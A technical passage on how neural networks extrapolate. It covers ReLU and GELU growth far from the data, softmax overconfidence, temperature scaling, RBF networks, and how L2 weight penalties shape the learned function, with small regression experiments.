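The GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is common in language models, is harder to predict from a single unit. It computes xΦ(x), with Φ again the standard normal distribution function, so it approaches the line x on the right and zero on the left. One might expect a GELU network to grow on one side and flatten on the other. But units with negative input weights do the reverse, and a network fitted to x² normally has both kinds. Two opposite units already give

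$$x\,\Phi(x) + (-x)\,\Phi(-x) = x\,\big(2\Phi(x) - 1\big),$$

which approaches |x| on both sides.

The trained GELU network had 34 units with positive input weights and 30 with negative ones. Its slope far from the data was 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At x = 200 it predicted about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000. In a wider test, 14 of 15 GELU networks grew without limit in both directions. In the other network, all the input weights ended up positive, so its output on the left became constant.

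Xu and colleagues found that MLPs can extrapolate well when the activation function resembles the target function. Networks with tanh, an S-shaped activation, extrapolated tanh targets but not the others, and only if the training range was wide enough. Two-layer networks with the activation x² extrapolated quadratic targets, but four-layer ones did not, because squaring three times produces polynomials of degree up to eight. Choosing an activation this way requires knowing the form of the target function beforehand.

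Normalising a hidden layer is another way to stop the growth. Layer norm subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying a distant input by ten multiplies both the values and their spread by about ten, so the normalised values hardly change. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that in infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, one such layer keeps the expected output bounded at every input, for any training set. They also showed that some training sets make the expected output of ReLU networks without layer norm grow without limit.

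In experiments on sine, linear and quadratic targets, ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while networks with layer norm quickly levelled off. The same study also trained networks to predict a structural property of proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested them on larger ones. Layer norm raised R² on the larger proteins from 0.31 to 0.50 and made almost no difference on the smaller ones. But levelling off gives wrong predictions for a linear target, and a bounded output can still be far from the true value.

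The guarantee also depends on how the network is trained. It holds for the solution that gradient descent reaches in the infinite-width limit, but Ziomek and colleagues showed that some parameter settings that minimise the training loss can give arbitrarily large outputs even with layer norm.

### From straight lines to near-certainty

Once a ray has entered its last region, each logit of a ReLU classifier is a straight line in α:

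$$a_k(\alpha x) = \alpha s_k + c_k.$$

The slope s_k is the dot product of x with row k of V. With two classes, softmax depends only on the difference between the logits:

$$p_1(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_1 - a_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(s_1 - s_2) - (c_1 - c_2)}}.$$

If s₁ is larger than s₂, the exponential shrinks to zero as α grows, and p₁ approaches 1. If s₂ is larger, p₂ approaches 1. Confidence approaches a value below 1 only if the slopes are exactly equal.

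For example, suppose a classifier with one input has logits a₁ = x and a₂ = −x. A ReLU network can represent these exactly, since x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x). The logit difference is 2x, so the confidence is about 0.88 at x = 1, 0.9975 at x = 3 and 0.99995 at x = 5. Suppose also that the cluster between −3 and −1 in the earlier diagram belongs to class 2 and the cluster between 1 and 3 to class 1. The confidence values inside the clusters are unremarkable, but at x = 10, seven units past the last training point, the classifier gives class 2 a probability of about two in a billion.

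Theorem 3.1 of Hein and colleagues extends this to any number of classes. Suppose that in every region, no two rows of V are identical. Then for almost any input x there is a class k such that

$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty} p_k(\alpha x) = 1.$$

As α grows, the predicted probability approaches 1 for the class whose logit has the largest slope along the ray. The gap between that logit and each of the others grows in proportion to α, so the other classes' probabilities shrink exponentially. The constants c_k affect how quickly this happens, but not which class the network favours in the limit.

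"Almost any" excludes directions in which two or more logits tie for the largest slope. The condition on the rows excludes regions where two logits have the same slope in every direction, because their difference would be constant there. Small networks can have such regions, although Hein and colleagues consider identical rows hardly imaginable in a normally trained network unless its output is constant anyway. If every hidden unit is off on one side of the data, V is zero there, so all its rows are identical and the confidence stays constant. The GELU network whose output became constant on the left is a very similar case.

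Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, proved a version of this result in which only one feature increases. It requires that V have no zero entries in the outer region and that the column for that feature have no repeated values. A zero entry means a feature has no effect on one of the logits, which can happen when a boundary between classes runs parallel to that feature's axis. In their two-dimensional example, about 6.3% of the plotted points lay where V had a zero entry.

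Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, extended the theorem to any subset of the inputs. The fixed features add a constant to each first-layer unit, like an extra bias, so the original theorem applies to the remaining features.

Hoffmann and Klein's application is a classifier that predicts the stage of Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan and the date. A new scan may look ordinary, but its date moves further from the training data as time passes. The training data came from 2005 to 2008 and the later test data from 2016 to 2025. They report that, in practice, predictions already reach the near-certain limit a few years after the last observation in a patient's record.

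The theorem is about ReLU networks, and Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to GELU. The same argument works for a network with one hidden layer of GELU units, because each logit approaches a straight line far from the data. With sigmoid or tanh units, the logits are bounded, so confidence has a maximum below 100%. This may not help much, because if the logit difference can reach 10, confidence can still reach 99.995%.

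### Why a fixed temperature cannot remove the limit

A common way to reduce a classifier's confidence is to divide all its logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. In the two-class example the logit difference becomes 2t/T:

| Distance t | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.9975 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 0.88 |
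| 50 | almost exactly 1 | 0.99995 |

At a temperature of 10, the classifier reaches the same confidence ten times farther out, but for any fixed T its confidence still approaches 1. The higher temperature also lowers confidence where there is data, from 0.98 to 0.60 at t = 2, in the middle of the right-hand cluster. For confidence to fall to 50% far from the data, T would have to grow faster than the distance.

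Hein and colleagues point out that refusing to answer when confidence is low doesn't help with inputs far from the training data, because they receive high confidence. Raising the threshold has limited use because the slope of a softmax probability with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is almost zero once p is close to 1. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) notes that a point at distance d from the decision boundary and a point at 10d can then have indistinguishable scores. Their logits still differ, but large logits alone don't show that an input is unfamiliar, since clear examples of a class also have them.

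Hein and colleagues concluded that the architecture had to change, and later work found architectures that provably avoid the problem. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose probability exceeds those of all the original classes far from the data. In the two-class example, a third logit that grew as t² would eventually overtake the original two, which grow only as t. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) instead combines the classifier with a second ReLU network that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. The combined confidence provably falls as the input moves away from the training data.

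### Radial basis functions return to uniform confidence

Radial basis function (RBF) networks have the opposite behaviour. Their logits are sums of bumps centred on the training points x₁, …, x_N:

$$a_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} w_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l\rVert^2}.$$

The number γ sets how narrow the bumps are. Far from all the training points, every bump is close to zero, so all the logits are too, and softmax gives each of the K classes a probability near 1/K.

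Theorem 3.2 of Hein and colleagues says how far is far enough. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point, and let A be the largest value, over all pairs of classes, of the sum of |w_{kl} − w_{jl}| over the training points. No two logits can then differ by more than A·exp(−γr²). It follows that every class probability is within ε of 1/K once

$$r^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\log\frac{A}{\log(1 + K\varepsilon)}.$$

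With two classes, γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, the required distance is about 2.5. In the two-cluster example, confidence would be at most 51% for all x beyond 5.5, where the ReLU classifier's confidence is above 99.99%.

The middle of the gap is only one unit from the nearest data, so with γ = 1 the theorem guarantees nothing there. Narrower bumps would extend the guarantee into the gap, but they would also make the classifier uncertain close to the training points. An RBF network also returns to 1/K even when the trend in the data continues.

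Putting an RBF layer on top of an ordinary network may not preserve this behaviour. *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) warns that the ordinary layers can map very different inputs to nearly the same features. An unfamiliar input's features may then be close to a centre, where the final layer gives high confidence.

### Bounded inputs and gaps

Theorem 3.1 requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1, so a ray from the origin leaves the range of valid images after a finite distance. If an image's brightest pixel is 0.5, the image can be scaled up by at most a factor of 2. If the logit difference starts at 2 and grows in proportion, confidence rises from 0.88 to only 0.98.

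Inputs inside the box can still receive very high confidence. A small digit image has 784 pixels, so if each one changes the logit difference by 0.05 as it goes from 0 to 1, together they can change it by about 39. Confidence inside the box therefore depends on the slopes that training produces, which the theorem does not determine. Hein and colleagues could get their image classifiers to 99.9% confidence by scaling up random noise, but mostly with pixel values outside the valid range.

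An unfamiliar image also usually differs from the training images in content rather than scale. The shoe given to a digit classifier is not a scaled-up digit, so the theorem does not apply to it. Classifiers often become less confident on unfamiliar photographs.

The theorem also does not cover gaps between training inputs. Suppose both clusters in the diagram belong to class 1 and the logit difference is 6 at each edge of the gap. If the network has no kinks in between, the difference stays at 6 and confidence is 0.9975 across the whole gap. If the clusters belong to different classes, with differences of 6 and −6, the line must cross zero and confidence falls to 50% in the middle. This drop comes from the change of label, since the amount of data in the gap is the same in both cases.

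## What an L2 penalty does to the shape of the learned function

An L2 penalty acts on weights, but many weight settings produce the same function, so its effect on the function depends on how small the weights producing each function can be. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the smallest penalty with which the network can represent a function is essentially the total amount by which the function's slope changes. A straight line has no change of slope, so the penalty does little to stop the function from continuing in a straight line indefinitely.

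### One unit: the penalty becomes an absolute value

Take a single ReLU unit with no bias, v·max(0, wx), where w is positive. For positive x its slope is a = vw. Doubling w and halving v leaves the slope the same but changes v² + w². The smallest possible value follows from

$$v^2 + w^2 = (|v| - |w|)^2 + 2|vw| \;\ge\; 2|a|,$$

with equality when |v| = |w|. A slope of 4 costs 8 if both weights are 2, but 17 if they are 1 and 4.

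Suppose the only training point is x = 1 with target 3. With the cheapest weights for each slope, the penalised loss becomes

$$(a-3)^2 + \lambda(v^2 + w^2) \;=\; (a-3)^2 + 2\lambda|a|.$$

For positive a the derivative is 2(a − 3) + 2λ, which is zero at

$$a = 3 - \lambda \qquad (0 \le \lambda \le 3).$$

At λ = 0.5 the slope is 2.5 and both weights are about 1.58. The unit predicts 2.5 at the training point and 25 at x = 10, where an unpenalised fit would predict 30. Once λ reaches 3, the slope is zero, so the unit outputs zero everywhere.

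The L2 penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the slope because the network multiplies two penalised weights. A penalty of λa² on the slope itself would instead divide it by 1 + λ, as in the earlier linear model, so the slope would be 2 at λ = 0.5 and would never reach zero.

As in that model, training may stop long before reaching the minimum of the penalised loss. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the data term leaves v² − w² unchanged, so only the slow shrinkage from the penalty brings the two weights closer in size.

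### A whole hidden layer: a cost on changes of slope

With a bias, the unit v·max(0, wx + c) changes slope by v|w| at its kink. If the penalty leaves out the biases, the smallest sum of squared weights that can produce this unit is 2|vw|, which is twice the size of the kink. Summed over all units, the penalty is at least 2λ times the total absolute change of slope.

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, derived the exact cost for one-dimensional inputs. They allowed any number of hidden units and defined R(f) as the smallest value of half the sum of squared weights, biases excluded, with which such networks can approximate f arbitrarily well. Their result is

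$$R(f) = \max\left(\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} |f''(x)|\,dx,\;\; |f'(-\infty) + f'(\infty)|\right).$$

The integral is the total change of slope, and each kink contributes the size of its jump. The second term, which contains the slopes at the far left and far right, is needed because an ordinary ReLU network can only represent a straight line by combining kinked units. The line ax needs two of them, a·max(0, x) − a·max(0, −x), and their kinks cancel, so the total change of slope is zero even though the penalty is 2|a|.

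The formula takes the larger of the two terms because a network can get some straight-line slope at no extra cost. It can make a kink at b with a unit that is on to the right of b or with one that is on to the left, and the two choices differ by a straight line:

$$\max(0, x-b) - \max(0, b-x) = x - b.$$

The network needs extra units only if the sum of its two end slopes is larger in size than the total of the slope changes at its kinks, each counted as positive. The larger of these two amounts determines the smallest possible L2 penalty. It is 1 for max(0, x), and 2 for both the line x and the function |x|.

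Minimising the loss plus λ times the sum of squared weights is therefore equivalent to minimising the loss plus 2λR(f). Savarese and colleagues note that this holds for finite networks too, as long as they have slightly more hidden units than training points. The equivalence assumes that training finds the global minimum.

As with linear models, if the network can fit the data exactly, the solution approaches a minimum-norm fit as λ goes to zero. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) proves a general version of this result, in which the penalised solutions stay bounded and any limit point has the smallest norm among the weights that achieve the best fit.

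### What minimum-norm solutions do in gaps and beyond the data

*Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) describes every exact fit of this kind. The network has one hidden layer and an unpenalised linear term, ax + b, that bypasses it. The penalty on a function is then just its total change of slope, which is zero for a straight line.

The shape of a minimum-norm solution depends on the curve that joins neighbouring data points with straight lines. At each interior data point, this curve bends upwards, downwards or not at all. If it bends in opposite directions at two neighbouring points, or doesn't bend at one of them, every minimum-norm solution is a straight line between them. If it bends the same way at both, the solution between them may be any piecewise linear function that bends that way throughout and stays within certain limits. Beyond the outermost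 data points, every solution continues the line through the two nearest data points indefinitely.

For example, take four points of y = x², at x = −3, −1, 1 and 3. The connecting lines have slopes of −4, 0 and 4, so the curve bends upwards at both edges of the gap between −1 and 1. In the gap, a solution must lie below the line y = 1 and above the extensions of the two outer lines, which meet at (0, −3):

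```
 x = -1                    x = 1
   *-------- y = 1 --------*
     \                   /
        \  any convex  /
          \  curve   /
            \      /
              \  /
            (0, -3)
```

The prediction at x = 0 can therefore be anything from −3 to 1, at the same cost. The true value is 0.

Past x = 3, every minimum-norm solution has a slope of 4 and predicts 37 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. Levelling off after the last data point would require another kink of size 4, raising the total change of slope from 8 to 12, so the L2 penalty favours continuing the trend over returning to a typical value. If the output is the difference between two logits, continuing the trend pushes softmax confidence towards 1.

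*Sparsest Piecewise-Linear Regression of One-Dimensional Data* (Debarre, Denoyelle and colleagues, 2020) finds the same structure by studying the slope-change penalty directly. The solution is unique only if the connecting curve never bends the same way at two neighbouring points. Otherwise there are infinitely many solutions, which together fill triangles like the one above. Savarese and colleagues saw this non-uniqueness in practice when they fitted ten points with networks of 20 and 100 hidden units at λ = 10⁻⁵. Both networks reached the lowest possible cost, 4.35, but they learned different functions, with one changing slope abruptly where the other changed slope gradually.

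Minimum-norm solutions can therefore disagree in a gap in the training data, yet they agree exactly in the region where their error can grow without limit. They agree there because of the penalty, not the data.

Noise makes extrapolation unreliable even if the true function is a straight line. The last two points alone determine the final slope of an exact fit. If they are 0.1 apart and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the slope has a standard error of about 1.4. Seven units further on, the prediction has a standard error of about 10, which is a hundred times the standard deviation of the noise.

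These solutions are accurate close to the training data when the data has no noise. Hanin proved that they are never steeper than the steepest line between neighbouring data points. If the true function never has a slope steeper than K, the error at distance d from the nearest training input is at most 2Kd. For evenly spaced training inputs, this is the best possible guarantee inside the training region, up to a constant factor. The bound also holds outside that region, where it grows with distance.

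Hanin left whether gradient descent reaches these solutions as an open problem. He points to earlier work on stochastic gradient descent with random noise added to the labels. Under some assumptions, that procedure favours exactly the same set of functions without an L2 penalty.

### What a stronger penalty changes

At larger λ the network no longer fits the targets exactly. Debarre and colleagues showed that it instead exactly fits values that the penalty has shifted away from the targets, and does so with the smallest possible penalty. Everything that holds for exact fits, including the straight continuation beyond the data, therefore holds for the fit to these shifted values.

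In the example with four points of x², and with squared-error loss, the fitted values are 9 − λ/2 at the outer points and 1 + λ/2 at the inner ones. The slope beyond x = 3 is

$$4 - \frac{\lambda}{2} \qquad (0 \le \lambda \le 8).$$

At λ = 1 the prediction at x = 10 falls from 37 to 33, which is further from the true value of 100. At λ = 8 both kinks disappear, and the network predicts 5 everywhere, which is the mean of the targets.

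The function levels off in this case only because the data are symmetric. Debarre and colleagues proved that above some finite λ, the solution is the ordinary linear regression line, whatever its slope. If the four targets were on the line y = 2x instead, the network could fit them with its free linear unit without incurring any penalty, and it would predict 20 at x = 10 for every value of λ.

### Networks without a free linear unit

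Standard MLPs have no unpenalised linear unit, so the penalty also applies to straight lines, and R(f) depends on the function's slopes beyond the outermost data points. Savarese and colleagues proved that joining the data points with straight lines still gives a minimum-norm fit if these end slopes are chosen to minimise R(f). They can differ from the slopes of the outermost connecting lines.

Consider again the four points on y = 2x. The full line has two end slopes of 2 and costs 4. Let the slope fall by p on the far left and by q on the far right. The cost becomes

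$$\max(p + q,\; 4 - p - q),$$

which is smallest, at 2, whenever p + q = 2. The slope beyond x = 3 can then be anything from 0 to 2. If the penalty leaves out the biases, the bend can also come anywhere past the last data point. At x = 10 the minimum-norm predictions range from 6 to 20, so the penalty allows the function to level off but does not require it.

The free linear unit makes no difference in the x² example because the end slopes, −4 and 4, add up to zero. In general, the outermost slopes continue unchanged if the absolute value of their sum is no larger than the total change of slope inside the data. This condition usually holds for data that bend a lot, but less often for data with a steady trend.

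A large enough λ affects a standard MLP differently from Hanin's network. If the output bias isn't penalised, constant functions are the only ones the MLP can represent with zero penalty. A large enough λ then flattens the whole function to the constant that best fits the training data, which for squared error is the mean of the targets.

### Penalising the biases

Many proofs leave the biases out of the penalty for convenience. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, showed that including them changes the solution. The cheapest version of a unit then costs 2|v|√(w² + c²) instead of 2|vw|. Since its kink is at x = −c/w, the total cost of a function with a free linear unit becomes

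$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \sqrt{1+x^2}\;|f''(x)|\,dx,$$

again for half the sum of squares. A kink at x = 3 costs about 3.2 times as much as an equal one at zero, so the result can depend on how the inputs are centred.

This weighting makes the minimum-norm fit unique. In the x² example, two kinks of size 4 at −1 and 1 would have a penalty of 11.3, while a single kink of size 8 at zero has a penalty of 8, so the solution is 4|x| − 3. In the middle of the gap it equals −3, which is further from the true value than any other value possible without the weighting.

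Boursier and Flammarion proved that all the kinks of the minimum-norm fit lie within the range of the training inputs. This fit also has the fewest kinks of any exact fit, although this can fail if six or more consecutive points bend the same way. Beyond the data, it still continues the line through the last two points. The larger penalty on distant kinks further discourages bending there.

Boursier and Flammarion trained networks with 200 hidden units, λ = 0.001 and no free linear unit. When the biases were penalised, the trained function had two kinks, the fewest that could fit the data. Without that penalty, the kinks were scattered and part of the curve was almost smooth. These results agree with the theory, although it assumes a free linear unit. They say that describing the minimum-norm fit exactly without this unit is a major challenge for future work.

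### Several inputs

With several inputs, a ReLU unit changes the function's slope across a flat boundary, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. The balancing argument still applies. For a unit with input weights w and output weight v, the smallest L2 penalty achievable by rescaling w and v without changing the function is 2|v|‖w‖, which is twice the change in slope across the boundary.

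*A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) extended the analysis of Savarese and colleagues to this case. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, derive the resulting formula again for networks with a free linear unit:

$$R(f) = c_d\, \big\|\mathcal{R}\,(-\Delta)^{\frac{d+1}{2}} f\big\|.$$

Here d is the number of inputs, c_d is a constant, and Δ is the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each input. The Radon transform 𝓡 integrates a function over every flat boundary. Together they recover the size of the fold along each boundary, and the norm adds up the absolute sizes. With one input, the formula reduces to the total change of slope.

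Ongie and Parhi also prove that any N training points have a solution with at most N folds plus a linear part, provided the inputs are varied enough to determine a linear function. Like any finite ReLU network, this solution eventually becomes a straight line along every ray. But other solutions may exist, and the theorem does not determine their slopes far from the data. Boursier and Flammarion expect that fully describing minimum-norm fits with several input variables will be very challenging.

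Functions that return to zero can have a finite L2 penalty. Savarese and colleagues constructed a round bump from infinitely many units oriented in all directions. The bump decays towards zero far from its centre and has a finite penalty. Sums of such bumps can fit any finite dataset. In contrast, a pyramid that is zero outside a diamond-shaped base has an infinite penalty in a network with one hidden layer and at least two inputs. Ongie and Parhi use this pyramid to show that depth matters, because a network with two hidden layers can represent it exactly with a finite penalty.

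### Deeper networks

Multiplying all the weights of an L-layer ReLU network without biases by a positive number c multiplies its output by c to the power L:

$$f_{c\theta}(x) = c^L f_\theta(x).$$

L is the number of weight layers, so a network with one hidden layer has L = 2. Shrinking every weight by 10% reduces the output by 19% in a two-layer network and by 65% in a ten-layer one. To get the same scaling in a network with biases, Ongie and Parhi multiply the weights by c and the biases of layer ℓ by c to the power ℓ.

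In a deep network, a small increase in the weights produces a large increase in the output, so an L2 penalty does not necessarily restrain deep networks more strongly than shallow ones. Multiplying the output of an L-layer network by α multiplies the sum of squared weights by only α^(2/L). Doubling the output therefore doubles the penalty in a two-layer network but adds only 15% in a ten-layer one.

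A chain with one unit in each layer shows the effect. Its slope a is the product of L weights, and the smallest sum of squares for that slope is L|a|^(2/L). With the same training point as before, x = 1 with target 3, the penalised loss is

$$(a-3)^2 + \lambda L\,|a|^{2/L}, \qquad\text{so a non-zero minimum satisfies}\qquad a = 3 - \lambda\, a^{\frac{2}{L}-1}.$$

At λ = 0.5, the slope is 2.5 for two layers, 2.64 for three and 2.78 for ten. With two layers, the slope falls steadily to zero as λ rises to 3. With ten layers, the best slope is about 2.7 at λ = 0.73 but drops to zero when λ is slightly larger. In a deep network, the penalty can thus leave the function almost unchanged over a range of λ, then reduce it to zero after a small further increase.

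For general ReLU networks, Ongie and Parhi prove a limit on steepness. If S is the sum of squared weights, biases excluded, then the slope in any direction is at most

$$\left(\frac{S}{L}\right)^{L/2}.$$

A small S therefore limits how fast the output can grow as the input moves away from the data, but it does not stop the growth. The limit is loose for deep networks unless S/L is small.

In very deep networks, the penalty hardly depends on how steep the function is. Ongie and Parhi cite bounds by Jacot that place the limiting value of S/L between two measures of how many independent directions the output varies in. For a network with one output, both measures equal 1 for every piecewise linear function that is not constant, so a gentle slope and a very steep one incur nearly the same penalty. With several outputs, the penalty favours functions that pass through few intermediate dimensions,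 but it still does little to limit their steepness.

The smallest weight norm needed to represent a function may also matter for classifiers trained with no L2 penalty. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) notes that this norm describes the bias of training on cross-entropy, the usual classification loss.

It is less clear how much depth changes the shape of the function, as opposed to its scale. Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, studied a different measure of size, one that does not shrink when a large output is spread over many layers. For one input, they proved that extra depth enlarges the set of ReLU functions within a given limit on this measure by at most a constant factor. They conclude that some well-known advantages of depth come from repeated rescaling across layers rather than from repeated use of the ReLU. The ordinary L2 penalty allows that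 rescaling, so their theorem does not apply to it directly.

Savarese and colleagues tried the ordinary L2 penalty on their ten data points, using networks with two, three and four hidden layers of 100 units. At λ = 10⁻⁵, each network learned a function that also minimised the cost for one hidden layer. They call the result anecdotal, and because the penalty is so weak, it mainly concerns which function a network learns among those that fit the points almost exactly.

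## Small regression experiments: fit to the data against behaviour elsewhere

Theorems about minimum-norm solutions describe the lowest point of the penalised loss, which a real training run may not reach. Small regression experiments show what trained networks do. Outside the range of the data, these networks mostly fail as the theory predicts. However, few of the experiments vary λ, and fewer still measure errors in gaps in the data.

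### Close fits that fail outside the data

In the earlier *Exactness at Inference* test on y = x² between −3 and 3, extra training points greatly reduced the error within that range, but they can reduce the error outside it much less. For example, a wide network that joined evenly spaced points with straight lines and continued the last line would predict 22.5 at x = 6 from 5 points and 26.9 from 150, while the true value is 36. The error would fall from 13.5 to 9.1, but more points could not bring it below 9, which is the error at x = 6 of the tangent to the curve at x = 3.

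Even within the range of the training data, training does not find the best fit that a network's size allows. Ten units can make at most 11 straight pieces, enough to follow x² between −1 and 4 to within 0.026. A trained ten-unit network in *Exactness at Inference* was off by up to 0.270. Across 24 networks of eight widths, each network's largest error was between 1.3 and 14.9 times the best possible for the number of pieces it used.

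*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) reports a larger test with a fixed penalty. The targets were 50 random polynomials of each degree from one to three, with 50,000 training inputs between −1 and 1 and test inputs between −2 and 2. ReLU networks with four layers of 128 to 512 units extrapolated the straight lines far better than the curves, consistent with the theorem of Xu and colleagues on linear targets. Networks did better on all three degrees when a quarter of their units computed x² and another quarter passed their input through unchanged. Half of the test inputs lay inside the training region, where errors are small, so the average test error understates the error outside it.

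That test used AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay directly, with the decay set to 0.1. But AdamW multiplies this number by the learning rate, which the search varied from 0.00001 to 0.001, so the same setting can penalise weights substantially in one run and hardly at all in another. Over the roughly 39,000 training steps, a weight that the data never affect would shrink to 14% of its initial value at the highest learning rate but only to 98% at the lowest.

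### Sine, linear and constant data

Experiments without a penalty provide a baseline for how networks behave in gaps between training points. In one set of univariate experiments, ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 10,000 units were trained on ten-point datasets by full-batch gradient descent on the squared error. The networks' initial output was exactly zero, so no random initial function could remain after training.

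Jin and Montúfar proved that, for suitable starting weights, very wide networks of this kind approach the natural cubic spline, the smooth curve through the data points that minimises the integral of f″(x)². An L2 penalty instead favours a small integral of |f″(x)|, which allows sharp kinks. Networks trained with and without the penalty can therefore differ in the gaps between data points, even if both fit the data exactly.

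On ten points of a sine wave between 0 and 2π, the largest difference between the network and the spline fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the network's width. With ten units, the network came within about 0.004 of the spline on constant data, compared with 0.4 on the sine data. The difference was also small on linear data, though it first rose and then fell as the networks grew.

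The sine experiments also tested a gap and an outer region. With the middle three points removed, the networks followed the spline across the gap, and the spline nearly matched the sine. With the last three points removed, the networks continued down in a straight line, while the sine turned back up. The remaining data ended at 4π/3, where the sine is −0.87 and its slope is −0.5. A line with that slope would reach −1.9 at 2π, where the true value is 0.

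The good result in the gap depended on the target being a sine, which is close to the smoothest curve through those seven points. A function with an extra bump in the middle could have given the same training data. Networks with two hidden layers and more than 150 units reached lower training losses than the shallow ones, but the functions they learned were less smooth and no longer matched the spline between the points.

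Extrapolation still depends on arbitrary design choices when the data are noisy. *Improving predictions by nonlinear regression models from outlying input data* (2020) describes a test with 100 training points whose noise had twice the standard deviation of the signal. The average predictions of several networks were very similar for three activation functions inside the training region, but quite different outside it. In some cases, a straight line extended from the edge of the data was closer to the truth than the network's extrapolation.

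### What weight decay changes between data points

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, compared λ = 0 with λ = 0.001 on a target that was zero between −1/3 and 1/3 and rose with a slope of 0.2 on either side. They used four noiseless training points, at x = −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. The network had one hidden layer of 200 ReLU units and no output bias, and they trained it for 80,000 steps of full-batch gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1. They computed the test error on 10,000 evenly spaced inputs between −1 and 1, so it mostly measured behaviour between the training points.

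Without weight decay, the network fitted the points quickly and its kinks stayed scattered. With weight decay, it also fitted them within a few hundred steps, but the test error fell much later, as the function slowly approached the target. Most of the 200 units either shrank to near zero or gathered into two groups, each acting almost like a single unit.

Weight decay moves the kinks indirectly. It prevents the network from fitting the targets exactly and leaves an error at the training points of approximately

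$$f(X) - y \approx -\lambda\,(K + \lambda I)^{-1} y.$$

This is the error of kernel ridge regression, where K is now the network's current neural tangent kernel (NTK) divided by the number of training points. The small remaining error keeps pulling each unit's kink towards one of a few positions where the unit could best reduce the error. As the weights shrink, so does K, which increases the error and strengthens the pull. At λ = 0, both the error and the pull almost vanish.

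The result is favourable partly because the target has an unusually low penalty. By calculation, this network needs half the sum of squared weights to be at least 0.42 to represent the target, and at least 0.47 to represent the V-shaped function 0.2|x| − 1/15, which passes through the same four points. At x = 0, the target is 0, the V is −0.067, and the natural cubic spline through the points is −0.02. If the V had been the true function, the training data would have been identical and weight decay would have led the network away from it.

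Even the order of those penalties depends on the architecture. An unpenalised linear unit would supply the constant −1/15 and lower the V's penalty to 0.40, below the target's. In further tests on targets with three kinks, Xu, Lin and colleagues found that the units formed more than three groups and that the penalty visibly distorted the final functions.

The effect of weight decay also depends on how long training runs. The training loss was lowest at step 447, when the weights of a unit that is off at every training point were still at 96% of their initial size. Weight decay had shrunk them to 20% after 16,000 steps and 0.03% after 80,000. A network stopped at the lowest training loss would have shown little of the penalty's effect on the gaps.

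In the same study, a network with no weight decay but much smaller initial weights also ended up with two dominant groups of units, though it took longer to fit the data. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) combined small initial weights with λ = 0.01 on nine training points with two inputs each. In a 1,000-unit network, the units in each cluster pointed in the same direction to within 0.045 degrees. Clustering makes a network simpler, but doesn't by itself show that its predictions between the training points are right.

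### The trade in a single unit

A calculation with the one-unit model from the previous section shows the benefits and drawbacks of a stronger penalty. The unit is trained on one point, x = 1 with target 3, and its slope is 3 − λ for λ up to 3. The last two columns give the error at x = 10 if the true function is the line 3x, and if it follows 3x up to x = 1 and then stays at 3.

| λ | Squared training error | Prediction at x = 10 | Error if the truth is 3x | Error if the truth levels off at 3 |
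|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 25 | 5 | 22 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 30 | 3 |

A stronger penalty always worsens the fit at the training point and lowers the prediction at x = 10. Whether the lower prediction is more accurate depends on the true value there.

A smaller prediction is not a sign of uncertainty either. At λ = 3, the unit outputs 0 both at x = 10, where it has no data, and at x = 1, where the observed value is 3. A user who takes the typical training error as the error bar would see it grow from 0 to 3 as λ rises from 0 to 3. The error bar grows because the fit gets worse, and it is equally wide at every input, regardless of distance from the data.

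Shrinking towards zero helps only if zero is a sensible default. Zero is a plausible guess for a winter's day if the target is a temperature in degrees Celsius, but in kelvin it means absolute zero. Subtracting the average target before training, or leaving the output bias unpenalised, makes the average the default. The average is often a better guess, but it is still wrong if the trend in the data continues.

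### A case where zero is the right default

In *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), Laus, Parkinson and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct a signal of 64 numbers from 32 measurements. The networks had three linear layers, with 1,000 units in each hidden layer. All the training signals lay in a four-dimensional subspace, so their measurements varied in only 4 of the 32 possible directions. The network should ignore everything outside those 4 directions.

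They trained these networks by gradient descent at several values of λ. The relative error on the training data settled at about 10λ, so a larger λ gave a worse fit, but it also made the network's response to the 28 unused directions shrink faster. Without a penalty, gradient descent would leave random initial responses to those directions, as it left w₂ untouched in the earlier two-weight model.

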